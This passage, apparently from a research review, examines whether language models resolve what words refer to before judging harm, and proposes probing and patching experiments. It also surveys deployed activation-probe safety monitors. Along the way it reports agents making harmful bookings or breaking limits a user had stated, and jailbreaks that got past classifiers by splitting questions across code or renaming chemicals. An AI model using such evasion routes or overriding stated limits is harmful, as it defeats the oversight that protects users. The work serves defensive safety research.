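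Behaviour alone can't show which layers are responsible. The log of a harmful booking looks the same whether the model never combined the facts, combined them at a layer too late to affect its harm signal, or combined them in time but made the booking anyway. A correct refusal doesn't identify the layer either, since the model could have connected the facts at any point before its reply or in the reply itself.

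### What makes a warning effective

Where the agent read a warning affected the rate of harm more than who gave it. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash without written reasoning caused harm in 58.3% of runs when the person requesting the booking stated the hazard in the email, which the agent read on screen. The rate was 14.4% when the user's instruction quoted that person's warning word for word, and 7.6% when the user gave the warning directly.

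Stating the hazard also saves the agent from having to work it out. In a smaller pilot, Zhou and colleagues separated the effect of stating the hazard from the effect of having the facts close together, using only tasks in which the model could recognise the danger when asked. With written reasoning, DeepSeek caused harm in 65% of runs when the two facts were on different screens and 67% when they were on the same one, so bringing them together did not help by itself. Adding the conclusion to the screen reduced the rate to 25%, and putting it in the user's instruction reduced it to 1%.

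A general reminder to the agent to check for anything unsafe before each action was less effective. It cut harm by about 22 percentage points in the full test, but harm remained at 55.5% without written reasoning and 28.3% with it.

### Budgets in place of safety limits

If the problem were specific to detecting harm, models should have less trouble with limits unrelated to safety. Zhou and colleagues took 47 tasks involving physical danger and replaced each safety limit with an ordinary one, such as a budget or a deadline. For example, a doctor's advice to stay below 2,500 metres became a rule against booking tours that cost more than £250. The table shows how often DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash broke each kind of limit.

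| Limit | Reasoning | Limit only on screen | User states the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | No | 82.3% | 7.8% |
| Budget or similar | No | 100% | 61.0% |
| Safety | Yes | 52.6% | 1.5% |
| Budget or similar | Yes | 92.6% | 38.5% |

The agent broke ordinary limits even more often than safety limits. Its failure to act on facts from the screen is therefore a general weakness, which safety content partly reduces. A better harm signal might not fix the problem if the agent doesn't combine the facts.

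Without written reasoning, stating the conflict helped 35.5 points more with safety limits than with budgets. With reasoning, there was no clear difference (−3.0 points, with an uncertainty range of −20.7 to 15.6). The researchers had planned this comparison in advance, but budgets are an imperfect comparison because the agent often treated them as negotiable. In more than half of the runs in which it broke a limit the user had pointed out, its final message mentioned the limit and said it had gone ahead anyway.

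### Facts from earlier turns

*CoSafe* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024), an older test of harm spread over a conversation, tested five open models on 1,400 dialogues in which the last question referred back to something mentioned earlier. Attack success rates ranged from 13.9% to 56%. The share of harmful replies was higher than for single questions in three models and lower in two.

*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026) examined how harm and refusal signals change over a conversation in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Harmfulness directions separated harmful from harmless conversations better in later turns, most clearly in the middle and late layers. Husieva and Alvarez computed the refusal directions by comparing successful attacks with failed ones, so these directions are only a stand-in for refusal. They separated those two groups less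 well and varied more between models and layers. The stronger harm signal in later turns doesn't show that the models were combining facts, since the later messages may have been more explicit.

### Words that point to a picture

A picture can show what a word refers to. *MSTS* (Röttger, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) contains 400 prompts that pair text with an image, such as "Should I drink all of this?" with a photograph of bleach. The text doesn't mention anything dangerous, so a model has to work out from the picture what "this" refers to.

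The ten models tested are from 2024, so the error rates are out of date, but the types of error are still informative. Up to 14.0% of a model's replies were unsafe, and up to 54.0% were what the researchers call safe by accident. For example, when a user wrote that they planned to "eat this" above a picture of dishwasher tablets, one model replied that it had no information about what the user was going to eat. The reply was harmless, but the model had not identified what "this" referred to, and counting only unsafe replies would miss that failure.

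Naming the object in the text reduced MiniCPM-2.6's unsafe replies from 7.3% to 2.5%. GPT-4o, the other model tested this way, stayed at 1.0%. Both models misunderstood fewer prompts. Describing the picture is less reliable than naming the object, because the description may leave out the dangerous detail. *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026) reports that replacing pictures with captions did not help two of three models and helped the third only slightly.

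Oaphy, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *COMIC*, argue that safety filters should judge the requested action together with the part of the picture it refers to. It is difficult to test whether a model does this internally because many datasets of pictures and requests contain shortcuts. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, examined five public datasets and found that features of the pictures alone predicted many of the labels. One was the test set from *Multimodal Situational Safety* (2024), which was meant to test whether models judge a request in light of the picture. On that set, a probe without access to the request still ranked unsafe examples above safe ones about 90% of the time.

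Zhang and colleagues built groups of four examples by pairing a safe scene and a hazardous one each with a request to describe the scene and a request to act on it. For example, asking how to serve a dish is dangerous if the picture shows spoiled food, but asking for a description of the dish is not. Only one example in each group is unsafe, and a probe that uses only the picture or only the request can rank that example first in at most half of the groups.

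Linear probes were trained on the last token of the prompt, which comes after the picture and can draw on both the picture and the text. At layer 11 of Qwen3-VL-8B, about a third of the way through the model, the probe ranked the unsafe example first in 95.8% of groups. A probe at a similar depth in the smaller SmolVLM2-2.2B did so in 93.0% of groups.

A further test makes it doubtful that this result shows the models had already combined the scene with the request. Zhang and colleagues ran each model on the picture and the request separately, then gave a probe both sets of activations. The probe still succeeded in 93.0% of groups for Qwen and 85.9% for SmolVLM2, although the models had never processed the picture and request together.

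The probe can do this by adding two scores, one for a hazardous scene and one for a request to act. The total is highest when both are present, so the probe finds the unsafe example even if the model has not connected the scene and the request. The same method would fail on the two bottle requests, because they have the same parts and differ only in which liquid is in which bottle.

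## An experiment that would separate the two orders

No published study appears to have measured reference resolution and harm on the same prompts and at the same layers. The closest one, *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026), covers only binding. It examines whether a safety monitor can tell "the model plans to deceive the user" from "the user plans to deceive the model", which use the same words in different roles.

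The study tested three models with 12 to 27 billion parameters on sentences about pairs such as a doctor and a nurse. The sentences used every combination of each person's role (acting or being acted on) and position (first or second), so averaging over positions cancels any effect of word order. A linear probe on the whole activation at the end of the sentence identified the role about 98% of the time. Some proposed monitors would read only the small part of the activation that translates directly into words. A probe on that part was right 57% to 59% of the time, no better than on a random part of the same size.

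Dawlah and colleagues did not measure harm, and their main tests used a single layer of each model, so their results provide no evidence about whether models judge harm before or after resolving what words refer to. But the same kind of crossing works for the bottles.

### Crossing the contents with the bottle poured

The experiment can independently vary which bottle holds the bleach and which bottle the user wants to pour into the children's cups, giving four versions of the bottle prompt.

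| | "from bottle A" | "from bottle B" |
|---|---|---|
| Bleach in A, lemonade in B | Harmful (s_AA) | Harmless (s_AB) |
| Lemonade in A, bleach in B | Harmless (s_BA) | Harmful (s_BB) |

Here s is the harm probe's score at layer l. The first letter marks the bottle with the bleach, and the second marks the bottle poured. The interaction score is the average for the harmful prompts minus the average for the harmless ones:

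D(l) = (s_AA + s_BB − s_AB − s_BA) / 2.

The two prompts in each column contain exactly the same words. A score that depends only on which words appear is therefore equal within each column, and D is zero. Word order alone cancels too. Suppose a model always assumed that the cups would get the liquid mentioned last. It would give high scores to both prompts with bleach in bottle B, but one of those counts towards D and the other against it. In general, any score of the form

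s = c + f(bottle with the bleach) + g(bottle poured)

gives D = 0. Only a score that depends on the combination can make D differ from zero.

The next table uses invented numbers, on a scale where a typical harmless request scores 0 and a typical harmful one scores 1.

| | s_AA | s_BB | s_AB | s_BA | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 10 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Layer 20 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

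At layer 20, D is (0.90 + 0.85 − 0.30 − 0.25) / 2 = 0.60. The average of the four scores falls only from 0.60 to 0.575, so an experiment that recorded only the average would miss the change in D.

The harmful prompts are the ones in which the cups get bleach, so a probe that detected only the poured liquid would produce the same D. The experiment needs a second set of four prompts in which the user wants to clean the sink with liquid from bottle A or B. The poured liquid still varies, but neither choice is dangerous. A probe that detects harm should give a D near zero for the sink prompts, while one that detects the liquid should give about the same D as before. The difference between the two values of D is the part that reflects harm.

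### Which signal appears first

D shows when the harm score depends on the referent. To measure the response to the word alone, one can use the two harmless prompts, where the bleach stays in its bottle, and compare them with prompts that replace "bleach" with a neutral liquid such as water:

W(l) = (s_AB + s_BA) / 2 − n(l),

where n(l) is the average score with the neutral liquid. If n is 0.10 at both layers in the invented example, W falls from 0.50 at layer 10 to 0.175 at layer 20, while D rises from 0 to 0.60. That would be parallel reading, with the response to the referent partly replacing the response to the word.

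The third curve tracks the binding. Tang and colleagues trained probes for the contents of one box, and separate probes that detected only whether the prompt mentioned an object. The bottle version would have one probe for "the prompt mentions bleach" and one for "the poured bottle holds bleach". The mention probe should respond to all four prompts, and the contents probe only to the two harmful ones. Applying the formula for D to the contents probe's scores gives a binding readout, B(l).

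| Hypothesis | Word effect W | Interaction D | If a patch exchanges the bottles' contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface-first order | Appears before B | Stays near zero | Harm score and refusal stay the same |
| Referent-first order | Stays near zero | Appears with B or after it | Harm score and refusal follow the new contents |
| Parallel reading | Appears before B | Appears with B or after it | D reverses and W remains; refusal depends on how the readings combine |
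| Late judgment from words | Appears after B | Stays near zero | Harm score and refusal stay the same |

D cannot appear before the binding is available, because a score that separates the harmful pairings from the harmless ones already contains information about which bottle holds what. If D seems to come first, the binding probe has missed something or was applied to the wrong token. The hypotheses differ on when W appears and whether D appears at all.

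The experiment also needs prompts that call the bleach "the stuff that whitens shirts", to distinguish a referent-first model from one that reads in parallel and refuses only when both signals are present. Only the referent-first model should still refuse these prompts, provided it works out that the description means bleach.

#### Comparing onsets fairly

The onset of a curve depends on the threshold, the noise, the probe and the difficulty of the task as well as on the model, so researchers should choose a rule for locating it before looking at the results. They could define the onset as the first of three consecutive layers where the curve lies above the range that random directions produce, then check whether the order changes if they instead use the layer where each curve reaches half its maximum. Activations grow with depth, and dividing each score by its spread among prompts of the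 same kind keeps that growth from looking like a growing signal.

Whether the tasks are equally difficult has to be checked separately. When Dawlah and colleagues compared damage to binding with damage to recall, they required the model's accuracy on the two tasks to be within two percentage points, and two of their six comparisons did not meet that requirement. For the bottles, a useful comparison is a harmless property with the same structure, such as whether the cups get milk or lemonade, with a probe that reads only colour. If the interaction appears at the same layer for colour as for harm, the timing of D probably reflects the lookup rather than anything specific to judging harm.

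The curves also need to cover every token from the final "A" or "B" to the end of the template, because a model may not retrieve the contents until the last token. The harm score at a given token should be compared with the earliest binding readout at that token or any before it.

### Reading the binding with propositional probes

A ready-made instrument exists for the stored link between bottle and liquid. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, read whole statements such as "Alice lives in Laos" from the activations of Tulu-2-13b, a chat model with 40 layers. Linear probes at layer 20 label each token as a particular name, country, job or food, or as none of these. The method then matches each attribute to the name with the highest binding similarity,

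d(s, t) = h(s)ᵀ U S² Uᵀ h(t),

where h(s) and h(t) are the activations of two tokens at layer 15. The columns of U span the binding subspace, a small set of directions that carries the tags linking an entity to its attributes, and S gives each direction a weight.

To find this subspace, Feng and colleagues first erased the link between names and countries by moving the tags of two name-country pairs to their midpoint, so that the model matched names to countries only at chance. They then nudged one name's activation in a direction x and its country's in a direction y, with opposite nudges for the other pair, and defined F(x, y) as the average probability of the right answer. Directions that carry binding raise F when the two nudges match. The matrix of second derivatives, H = ∇x∇yF, measures this effect for every pair of directions. Swapping only its 50 strongest dimensions, out of 5,120,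 between two names was enough to exchange their countries, even in prompts with three people, although the dimensions were found using only two. Random subspaces of any size failed to do this without also swapping other content.

The probes recovered all six facts about two people in 97% of simple templated prompts, but in only 55% of short stories and 26% of Spanish translations. When the researchers added the instruction "Always answer the opposite", the model gave six correct answers for only 7% of the templated prompts, while the probes still recovered all six facts for 98%. Probes that stay accurate when the model's answers don't are useful here, because a model that refuses to pour may also refuse to say what the bottle holds.

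For the bottles, such a probe would show that the model has stored bleach with bottle A, but not that it has retrieved the bleach for the instruction, so the experiment also needs the contents probe at the later tokens. Feng and colleagues report that two mentions of the same entity share a tag, so the similarity between the final "A" and "bleach" could show whether the model has connected the instruction to the right pair.

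With three entities, the similarity did not clearly separate the second from the third, which is a reason to use only two bottles. The similarity also partly reflects word order. Because the researchers applied the same nudges at all layers, the subspace has no starting layer of its own, so d would have to be computed and checked separately at each layer.

### Exchanging the contents without changing the words

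Even a large D would not prove that refusal depends on the referent. *Compositional Unalignment* (Lee, Shu and Xiong, 2026) studied harm that arises only from combining an innocent picture with an innocent request. It found that removing directions that detected this harm almost perfectly either left refusals intact or made the model incoherent. The causal test has to change only the binding.

1. Estimate the difference between the two bottles' tags on harmless prompts, so that the patch contains nothing about bleach. This seems feasible. When Feng and Steinhardt took tags from tasks about fruit or coloured shapes and used them in a three-person task about capitals, the model was right 80% and 71% of the time, compared with 31% for random vectors.
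2. Take a harmless prompt, with bleach in bottle A and an instruction to pour bottle B, and exchange the tags on "bleach" and "lemonade".
3. In a separate run with the same patch, ask what bottle B holds. If the answer is still lemonade, the patch has failed, and the prompt provides no evidence about harm.
4. Without that question, measure the harm score at the end of the instruction, the refusal signal at the end of the template, and the reply itself.
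5. Do the same to the harmful prompts, where the exchange should make the request safe.

If the harm score depends entirely on the binding, a perfect patch turns D into −D. A patch that works on a fraction q of the prompts and does nothing to the rest gives

D′ = (1 − q)·D + q·(−D) = (1 − 2q)·D.

If D = 0.60 and the patch works 80% of the time, the expected D′ is −0.36. Comparing the measured D′ with −0.36 rather than −0.60 avoids mistaking a patch that sometimes fails for a harm score that only partly follows the referent.

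The harm score could change with the patch while the refusal does not. In that case, the harm score would depend on the referent, but the refusal would depend on something else, perhaps the word "bleach". Detecting this requires measuring harm and refusal separately, because Zhao and colleagues found the two signals at different tokens.

The patch can also give evidence about when the model uses the binding, which the onset of a probe does not measure. If the patch starts at layer l and continues to the top, attention heads in lower layers still read the original binding, and those above read the exchanged one. Raising l step by step shows the last starting layer at which the exchange still affects the harm score, and the last at which it affects the liquid the model names. If the exchange stopped affecting the harm score at layer 14 and the answer at layer 20 (again invented numbers), the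 harm score would depend on information about the contents from lower layers than the answer does.

Another patch could change which bottle the instruction refers to and leave the liquids alone. Dai and colleagues shifted the entity index at the name in the question, or at the last token, over layers 10 to 20, and the model's preference moved towards the neighbouring entity's attribute. If both patches change the harm score in the same way, either one is less likely to be working by damaging something else. Swapping the tags on the bottles in the opening sentence takes more care. Feng and Steinhardt found that the token after an entity also carries its tag, so the patch would have to cover "holds" as well as "A".

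### When the probe does the combining

In the crossed design, a request is harmful when the bottle poured is the one with the bleach. Let x be +1 if the bleach is in A and −1 if it is in B, and let y be +1 if A is poured and −1 if B is poured. Harm then depends on the product xy, which is +1 for the two harmful prompts and −1 for the others.

An activation may hold x and y separately before the model combines them. A linear probe on that activation gives c + ax + by, so D is zero. A quadratic probe can multiply entries of the activation, so it can compute k·xy itself and report D = 2k even though the model has not matched the bottle to its contents. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) describes the same problem in monitoring, where a reply is wrong if the model complies with a risky prompt or refuses a safe one. The paper notes that a quadratic combination of the risk and refusal scores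 can express this mismatch, while a linear one cannot do so cleanly.

A linear probe can also mislead. Layers mix their inputs in nonlinear ways, so an activation may contain traces of xy that the model doesn't use, and a probe trained on the bottle prompts could find them. The best protection is to train the harm probe on requests that have nothing to do with bottles and then leave it fixed, so that it has no chance to learn xy. If D still differs from zero, the activations must vary with the combination along a direction that marks harm elsewhere.

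Converting scores to probabilities can also create an interaction. Suppose the raw scores are 4 for s_AA, 2 for s_AB and s_BA, and 0 for s_BB. These scores are additive, so D = 0. The usual logistic conversion turns them into 0.98, 0.88, 0.88 and 0.50, and D becomes −0.14. D should therefore come from the raw scores.

A direct check is to give a probe the two pieces of information without the activation being tested. *Before the Choice* (2026), which looks for signs of planning in language models, includes a control that uses only the model's choice and information from the labels in the prompt. This control scored up to 100% on some targets, so a probe could have reconstructed the answer even if the model had not represented it when it made its choice. For the bottles, the control would run the opening sentence and the instruction separately, as in the earlier test on pictures and requests.

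Quadratic probes are still useful when D is zero. Dawlah and colleagues ran them to make sure that a negative result did not come from an overly simple probe. If even a quadratic probe detects no interaction at a layer, the ingredients are probably not both available there.

### Controls

Half of the prompts should list bottle B first, so that a bottle's letter and its place in the list vary independently. Some prompts should name the liquid first, as in "The bleach is in bottle A", because that order changes how models look it up. The liquids should have the same number of tokens, or swapping them will shift the positions of later words.

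A harm probe trained on other material may again react to vocabulary rather than harm. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* offers up to a million examples in pairs that share as many words as possible, and a probe trained on them should react less to the word "bleach" itself. But it might also miss a word-based signal that the model uses. The experiment therefore also needs a probe trained on ordinary prompts, and a test of whether removing that probe's direction reduces refusals of the harmless bottle prompts. If it does not, W may reflect the probe rather than the model.

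The binding probe also has to work on words it did not see in training. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, the probe that identified roles well at the end of the sentence was right only 28% of the time on a new pair of people, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. A contents probe trained on milk and juice could fail on bleach in the same way, and that failure would look like late binding.

As *harmfulness directions in olmo 1* warns, a harm probe may score well even at initialisation. Running the whole analysis on a randomly initialised copy of the model would show how much of each curve does not depend on learning.

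*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports that steering Llama-3.1-8B along a harm direction at first appeared to flip 23% of the model's judgments. The harm direction flipped none in a rerun that matched the size of the steering vectors and added a random direction for comparison. Matching size may not be enough, since a random vector often disturbs a model less than a real direction of the same length. Zhang and colleagues also enlarged their random vectors by a factor of 1.7 to 4.7, until these vectors changed the output on harmless prompts as much as the real direction did. A further control for the binding patch is to swap tags with a third bottle that nobody pours.

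The experiment needs to check that the model can resolve the reference. Zhang and colleagues kept a prompt with an inserted harm word only if the model, in a separate chat, named that word with a probability above 90%. This experiment can similarly ask the model what the poured bottle holds and drop the prompts it gets wrong. Such a filter can remove most of the prompts. Only 55 of Zhang and colleagues' 321 passed when the word was at the start. Passing shows only that the model can resolve the reference when asked, so the readouts on the original instruction are still necessary. A version that states that the poured bottle is poisonous would test whether the model refuses such requests when there is nothing to work out.

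The experiment should include several models. Dawlah and colleagues removed the readable part of the activation at the person's name and measured how often the models still got the role right. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, accuracy fell from 99% to 74%, while recall of other facts about the people held up. In Qwen3.6-27B, a model of the same size, accuracy fell only from 79% to 77%. In Gemma-3-12B, it fell from 88% to 74%, but recall fell too, so the damage was not specific to binding. The results differed between the three models, and the order of harm and reference may vary just as much.

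## Choosing layers and token positions for harm probes and steering

Developers already use probes to monitor chat models, so they have to choose layers and token positions without knowing when a model resolves references. A poor choice can make a probe miss harm that the model has detected, or flag a harmless request because of a single word.

### What a probe can read at each token

Causal masking and the way models look up a bottle's contents limit what a probe can find at each token of the request to fill the children's cups from bottle A.

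| Token | What its activations can reflect | What they may lack |
|---|---|---|
| "bleach" | The liquid, its hazards and its bottle's tag | The cups and the choice of bottle |
| Final "A" | The instruction and the chosen bottle | The bottle's contents, if the model looks them up later |
| Last token of the instruction | The whole request | Contents that the model retrieves only at the end of the template |
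| Last token of the template | The whole request and any retrieved contents | A harm signal separate from refusal |
| Tokens of the reply | The request and everything the model has written | Nothing from the request, but the model has already begun to answer |

The last tokens of the instruction and the template are the safest single positions in the prompt, whatever its word order. But the model may never look up the bottle's contents unless asked. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) describes prompted probing, which gives the model a description of the monitoring task before reading its activations. Adding a question such as "Could this request hurt someone?" after the request might trigger the lookup. This would add computation, and the probe would then show what the model can work out when asked, which may differ from what it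 does on its own.

### Combining scores from many tokens

Many probes read every token and combine the results, which is called pooling. The pooling method affects how well a probe can distinguish the two versions of the bottle prompt. Take a hypothetical prompt of 20 tokens in which "bleach" scores 0.9 in both versions. The last token scores 0.7 when the cups get bleach and 0.1 when they get lemonade, and all the other scores are low and the same in both versions. The maximum is 0.9 in both versions, so the difference is lost. With the mean, the difference remains but shrinks from 0.6 to 0.6/20 = 0.03.

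Averaging across token positions works less well on longer prompts. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, then tested them on prompts with an average length of more than 900,000 tokens, mostly code.

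| How the probe combines tokens | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of a linear probe's scores | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Highest moving average of a linear probe's scores | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Average weighted by learned attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest single token for each attention head | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest attention-weighted average over 10 tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |

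Taking the maximum causes false alarms because a long prompt has many tokens that could score highly by chance. If each token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would trigger the probe with probability 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^900,000, or about 59%. Averaging scores over short windows before taking the maximum removes most isolated spikes. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) applied this method to Llama-3.3-70B.

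Kramár and colleagues also fixed the problem by training on long prompts, but this multiplied the training cost by 22. The method in the last row, which they chose for further tests, still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns, compared with 9% of short attacks, so good pooling does not ensure that a probe recognises harm spread across a conversation.

#### Pooling changes the direction itself

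In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) studied 12 models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. In the four instruction-tuned models, Llorente-Saguer computed one harm direction from the last template token and another from a max-pooled vector, which takes the largest value of each entry across all tokens in the prompt. At the same layer, the two directions were 73° apart on average.

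Removing the last-token direction and training new probes lowered AUROC by 0.19 to 0.40 for last-token probes but changed it by at most 0.02 for max-pooled probes. The two directions are still related. The 73° angle between them corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.3, compared with typically about 0.03 for two random directions in spaces of this size. Each direction also ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones at least 90% of the time when applied to the other's activations.

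The angle doesn't establish that the models have two harm signals, and Llorente-Saguer leaves that question open. Part of the angle may reflect the difference between harm and refusal, since refusal is strongest at the last template token. Part may come from max pooling, which assembles a vector from entries at different tokens, so the model never computes that vector. A max-pooled direction can therefore detect harm well without being good for steering.

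### Choosing a layer

Researchers often choose the layer where harmful and harmless prompts are easiest to separate. Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026) do this in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, then train a linear classifier at that layer. But probes can separate harmful from harmless prompts in standard collections after a single layer by using trigger words and sentence form, so high accuracy doesn't show that a layer has information about what words refer to.

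Punctuation alone can be enough to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Llorente-Saguer found that every AdvBench prompt ended in a punctuation mark, compared with 0.1% of the Alpaca prompts. A classifier using only this difference reached an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer removed the final punctuation before choosing layers, but the best layer still depended on the pooling method. Switching from max pooling to the last token moved it from layer 20 to 12 in Qwen2.5-0.5B and from layer 7 to 11 in Llama-3.2-1B.

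A better procedure would add pairs of requests whose harm depends on a reference:

1. Train a probe at each layer and candidate position, using ordinary prompts and pairs of harmful and harmless requests on the same topic.
2. Set each threshold so that the probe flags 1% of harmless prompts. Keep the layers that detect nearly as many harmful prompts as the best one.
3. Test those layers on the bottle prompts and compute the interaction score D, which is zero unless the harm score depends on which bottle holds the bleach and which one the user pours. Repeat this with the sink prompts, where pouring bleach is safe.
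4. Choose the layer where D is largest for the cups after subtracting D for the sink.
5. Test the chosen probe on kinds of reference left out so far, such as pronouns, descriptions and program variables.

The second step uses a fixed false-alarm rate because methods with similar AUROCs can detect very different shares of harmful prompts at that rate. Two of Llorente-Saguer's methods had average AUROCs of 0.982 and 0.975, but detected 80% and 71% of harmful prompts when they flagged 1% of harmless ones.

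With these invented results, the usual approach would choose layer 6, and the new procedure would choose layer 22.

| Layer | Ordinary harmful prompts detected | D for the cups | D for the sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 96% | 0 | 0 |
| 14 | 95% | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 22 | 94% | 0.60 | 0.05 |

At layer 14, most of the score also appears for the sink, so the probe there is mainly detecting which liquid the user pours.

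Developers can include some reference-dependent pairs in a monitor's training data, because a monitor may combine the facts itself as long as it detects the danger. Training on these pairs would spoil an experiment on the model's own harm signal. Including them also makes the fifth step even more important, since the probe could learn a rule that works only for bottles.

### Reading several layers

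A probe can use activations from every layer instead of just one. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, joined the activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 into one vector and trained a linear probe on it to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 1.4% of the jailbreaks in their test set got past this probe. Probes that used fewer layers consistently did worse.

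Probing the extra layers adds little computation because the model has already computed the activations. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 entries per activation, a linear probe across all layers takes about 2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token. Running a separate model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

For the bottles, the interaction score of such a probe is the sum of the contributions from each layer:

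D = D(1) + D(2) + … + D(L).

If no layer's activations reflect the combination of bottle and contents, a linear probe on all the layers won't help. If one layer's do, the probe can use that layer without anyone identifying it first. But training on ordinary prompts does little to make the probe weight that layer above others that respond to words. Cunningham and colleagues did not test prompts like these, so their result supports reading many layers for detecting jailbreaks in general.

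Meyoyan and Del Corro, in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, also argue against relying on one token or layer. Their probe summarises the tokens within each layer and then combines the layers, learning from the training data how much weight to give each.

### Reading again as the model replies

A second reading during the reply can catch a referent that the model resolved too late for the first, or has only just written down. Attackers have exploited systems without a second reading. Cunningham and colleagues describe two kinds of attack that depend on what expressions refer to. In one, the prompt splits a harmful question among functions in a codebase and has the model reassemble it. In the other, the model gives dangerous chemicals harmless names.

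An older Anthropic system used one classifier for the prompt and another for the reply alone, and testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. With a single classifier that read the reply together with the prompt, they found 2 in 226,000, about half the rate. Two is a small number to base a comparison on, and the single classifier cost 50% more to run. Because it read text rather than the model's activations, the result shows the value of context when judging a reply but doesn't test probes.

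To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues run a linear probe throughout the reply and call a separate classifier only when the probe's score is high. They trained the probe on averages over 16 tokens and use a moving average in operation. Their training labels cover whole conversations, so when a harmful and a harmless conversation begin with the same words, ordinary training would push the probe's estimate of harm towards 50% for the shared beginning. The two bottle requests with bleach in A, for example, are identical until the final "A" or "B".

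They avoid this by weighting the error at token t by

w(t) = exp(z(t)/τ) / Σ exp(z(s)/τ),

where z(t) is the averaged score, τ is a constant that they set to 1, and the sum runs over all scored tokens s. If a conversation had only two scored tokens, with scores of −3 and 2, their weights would be 0.7% and 99.3%. The probe can therefore treat the beginning as harmless and respond only when the danger appears. The 16-token average has a drawback, however. A signal confined to the last token of the prompt would make up only a sixteenth of it, so the probe might miss it unless the signal continued into the reply.

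### Probes in deployed systems

Anthropic's system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 combines the probe with a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. During a month of tests on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of conversations to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05%. The system used about a fortieth of the computation that the single classifier needed. Anthropic estimates that it adds about 1% to the computation for running the model.

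An earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues), suggests that a detector using slightly more compute than a linear probe could do better. Linear probes matched a separate classifier 2% of the model's size, while retraining only the model's final layer as a detector beat a classifier a quarter of the model's size.

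Google has deployed probes in Gemini to detect cyberattacks, drawing on results from Kramár and colleagues. The researchers tested their probes only on prompts, using activations from a single middle layer. When they passed uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the uncertainty ranges were wide.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports activation classifiers on two models, Sol and Terra. If the classifiers detect signs of harmful content while the model generates text, the system pauses the output until a separate check decides whether to block it. OpenAI published only a summary of these safeguards, leaving out details that could help attackers. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), the safeguards for OpenAI's later Astra model build on the same system.

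The published designs probe different layers (all of them at Anthropic, one in Google's study), but they all use a probe that needs little compute to decide when a more compute-intensive check is worthwhile. This also suits requests that depend on what their words refer to, provided the probe's threshold is low enough to pass them on to that check.

### Steering before or after the reference is resolved

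Steering adds a further risk because the model keeps processing the added vector. Suppose a researcher adds a harm vector at the word "bleach" in an early layer. When the user pours from bottle A, the vector will reach the end of the prompt if the later lookup copies it along with the liquid's name, but will stay at "bleach" if the lookup copies only the name. If the model retrieves the wrong bottle, the vector may affect the wrong request. Adding the vector at every token also marks the lemonade, so the model might refuse both versions. These predictions from the binding experiments still need testing.

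Steering after a model retrieves the referent may be too late to change whether it refuses. If a model retrieved referents as late as Llama-3-70B does but turned harm into refusal as early as Sarvam-30B does, it would do most of the computation that determines refusal in layers before it retrieved the referent.

#### A vector that fades

Kompella and Mahajan tested how long the effect of a single addition lasts. They added the harm direction once, at layer 10 of Sarvam-30B's 19 layers, and estimated from each later layer how likely the model was to produce a refusal word. At layer 10, the log-probability rose by 1.70, making the word about 5.5 times as likely. The increase was 1.62 at layer 12 and 0.62 at layer 14, but at the output the log-probability was 1.31 lower than without steering.

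Kompella and Mahajan describe the effect as fading within about two layers, but by these figures it was almost intact at layer 12 and lost most of its strength over the next two layers. The estimates for the middle layers are rough because they apply the model's final conversion into words to activations that later layers would normally process first. The result at the output is the most reliable, and by that point the later layers had cancelled the addition or failed to pass it on.

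Adding the harm direction at every step of the reply did produce refusals, mostly on harmful prompts. At layer 10, the model refused 4% of harmless prompts. On harmful prompts, the harm direction caused refusals in 65% of cases, compared with about 13% for a random vector of the same size. A team that tests a vector only on the first word of the reply could therefore wrongly conclude that it has no effect.

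Intervening in late layers can still be useful. In Sarvam-30B's last layer, attention opposes refusal. Halving its output made the model refuse 54% of the harmful prompts and only 1 of 35 harmless ones, and raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts ordinary text, by 9%. Doubling the output of the specialised subnetworks that promote refusal in that layer more than doubled perplexity and damaged the replies. Weakening the opposition to refusal would help with the bottles only if the model's own refusal signal already distinguished the two requests.

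#### Personas and late refusal

A model's persona can also block a refusal at a late stage. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) computed a direction for a compliant persona and added it at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (32 layers) and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (28 layers). They then tried to restore refusals of 313 harmful prompts by either adding the refusal direction or removing the persona direction.

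| Intervention | Llama refuses | Qwen refuses |
|---|---|---|
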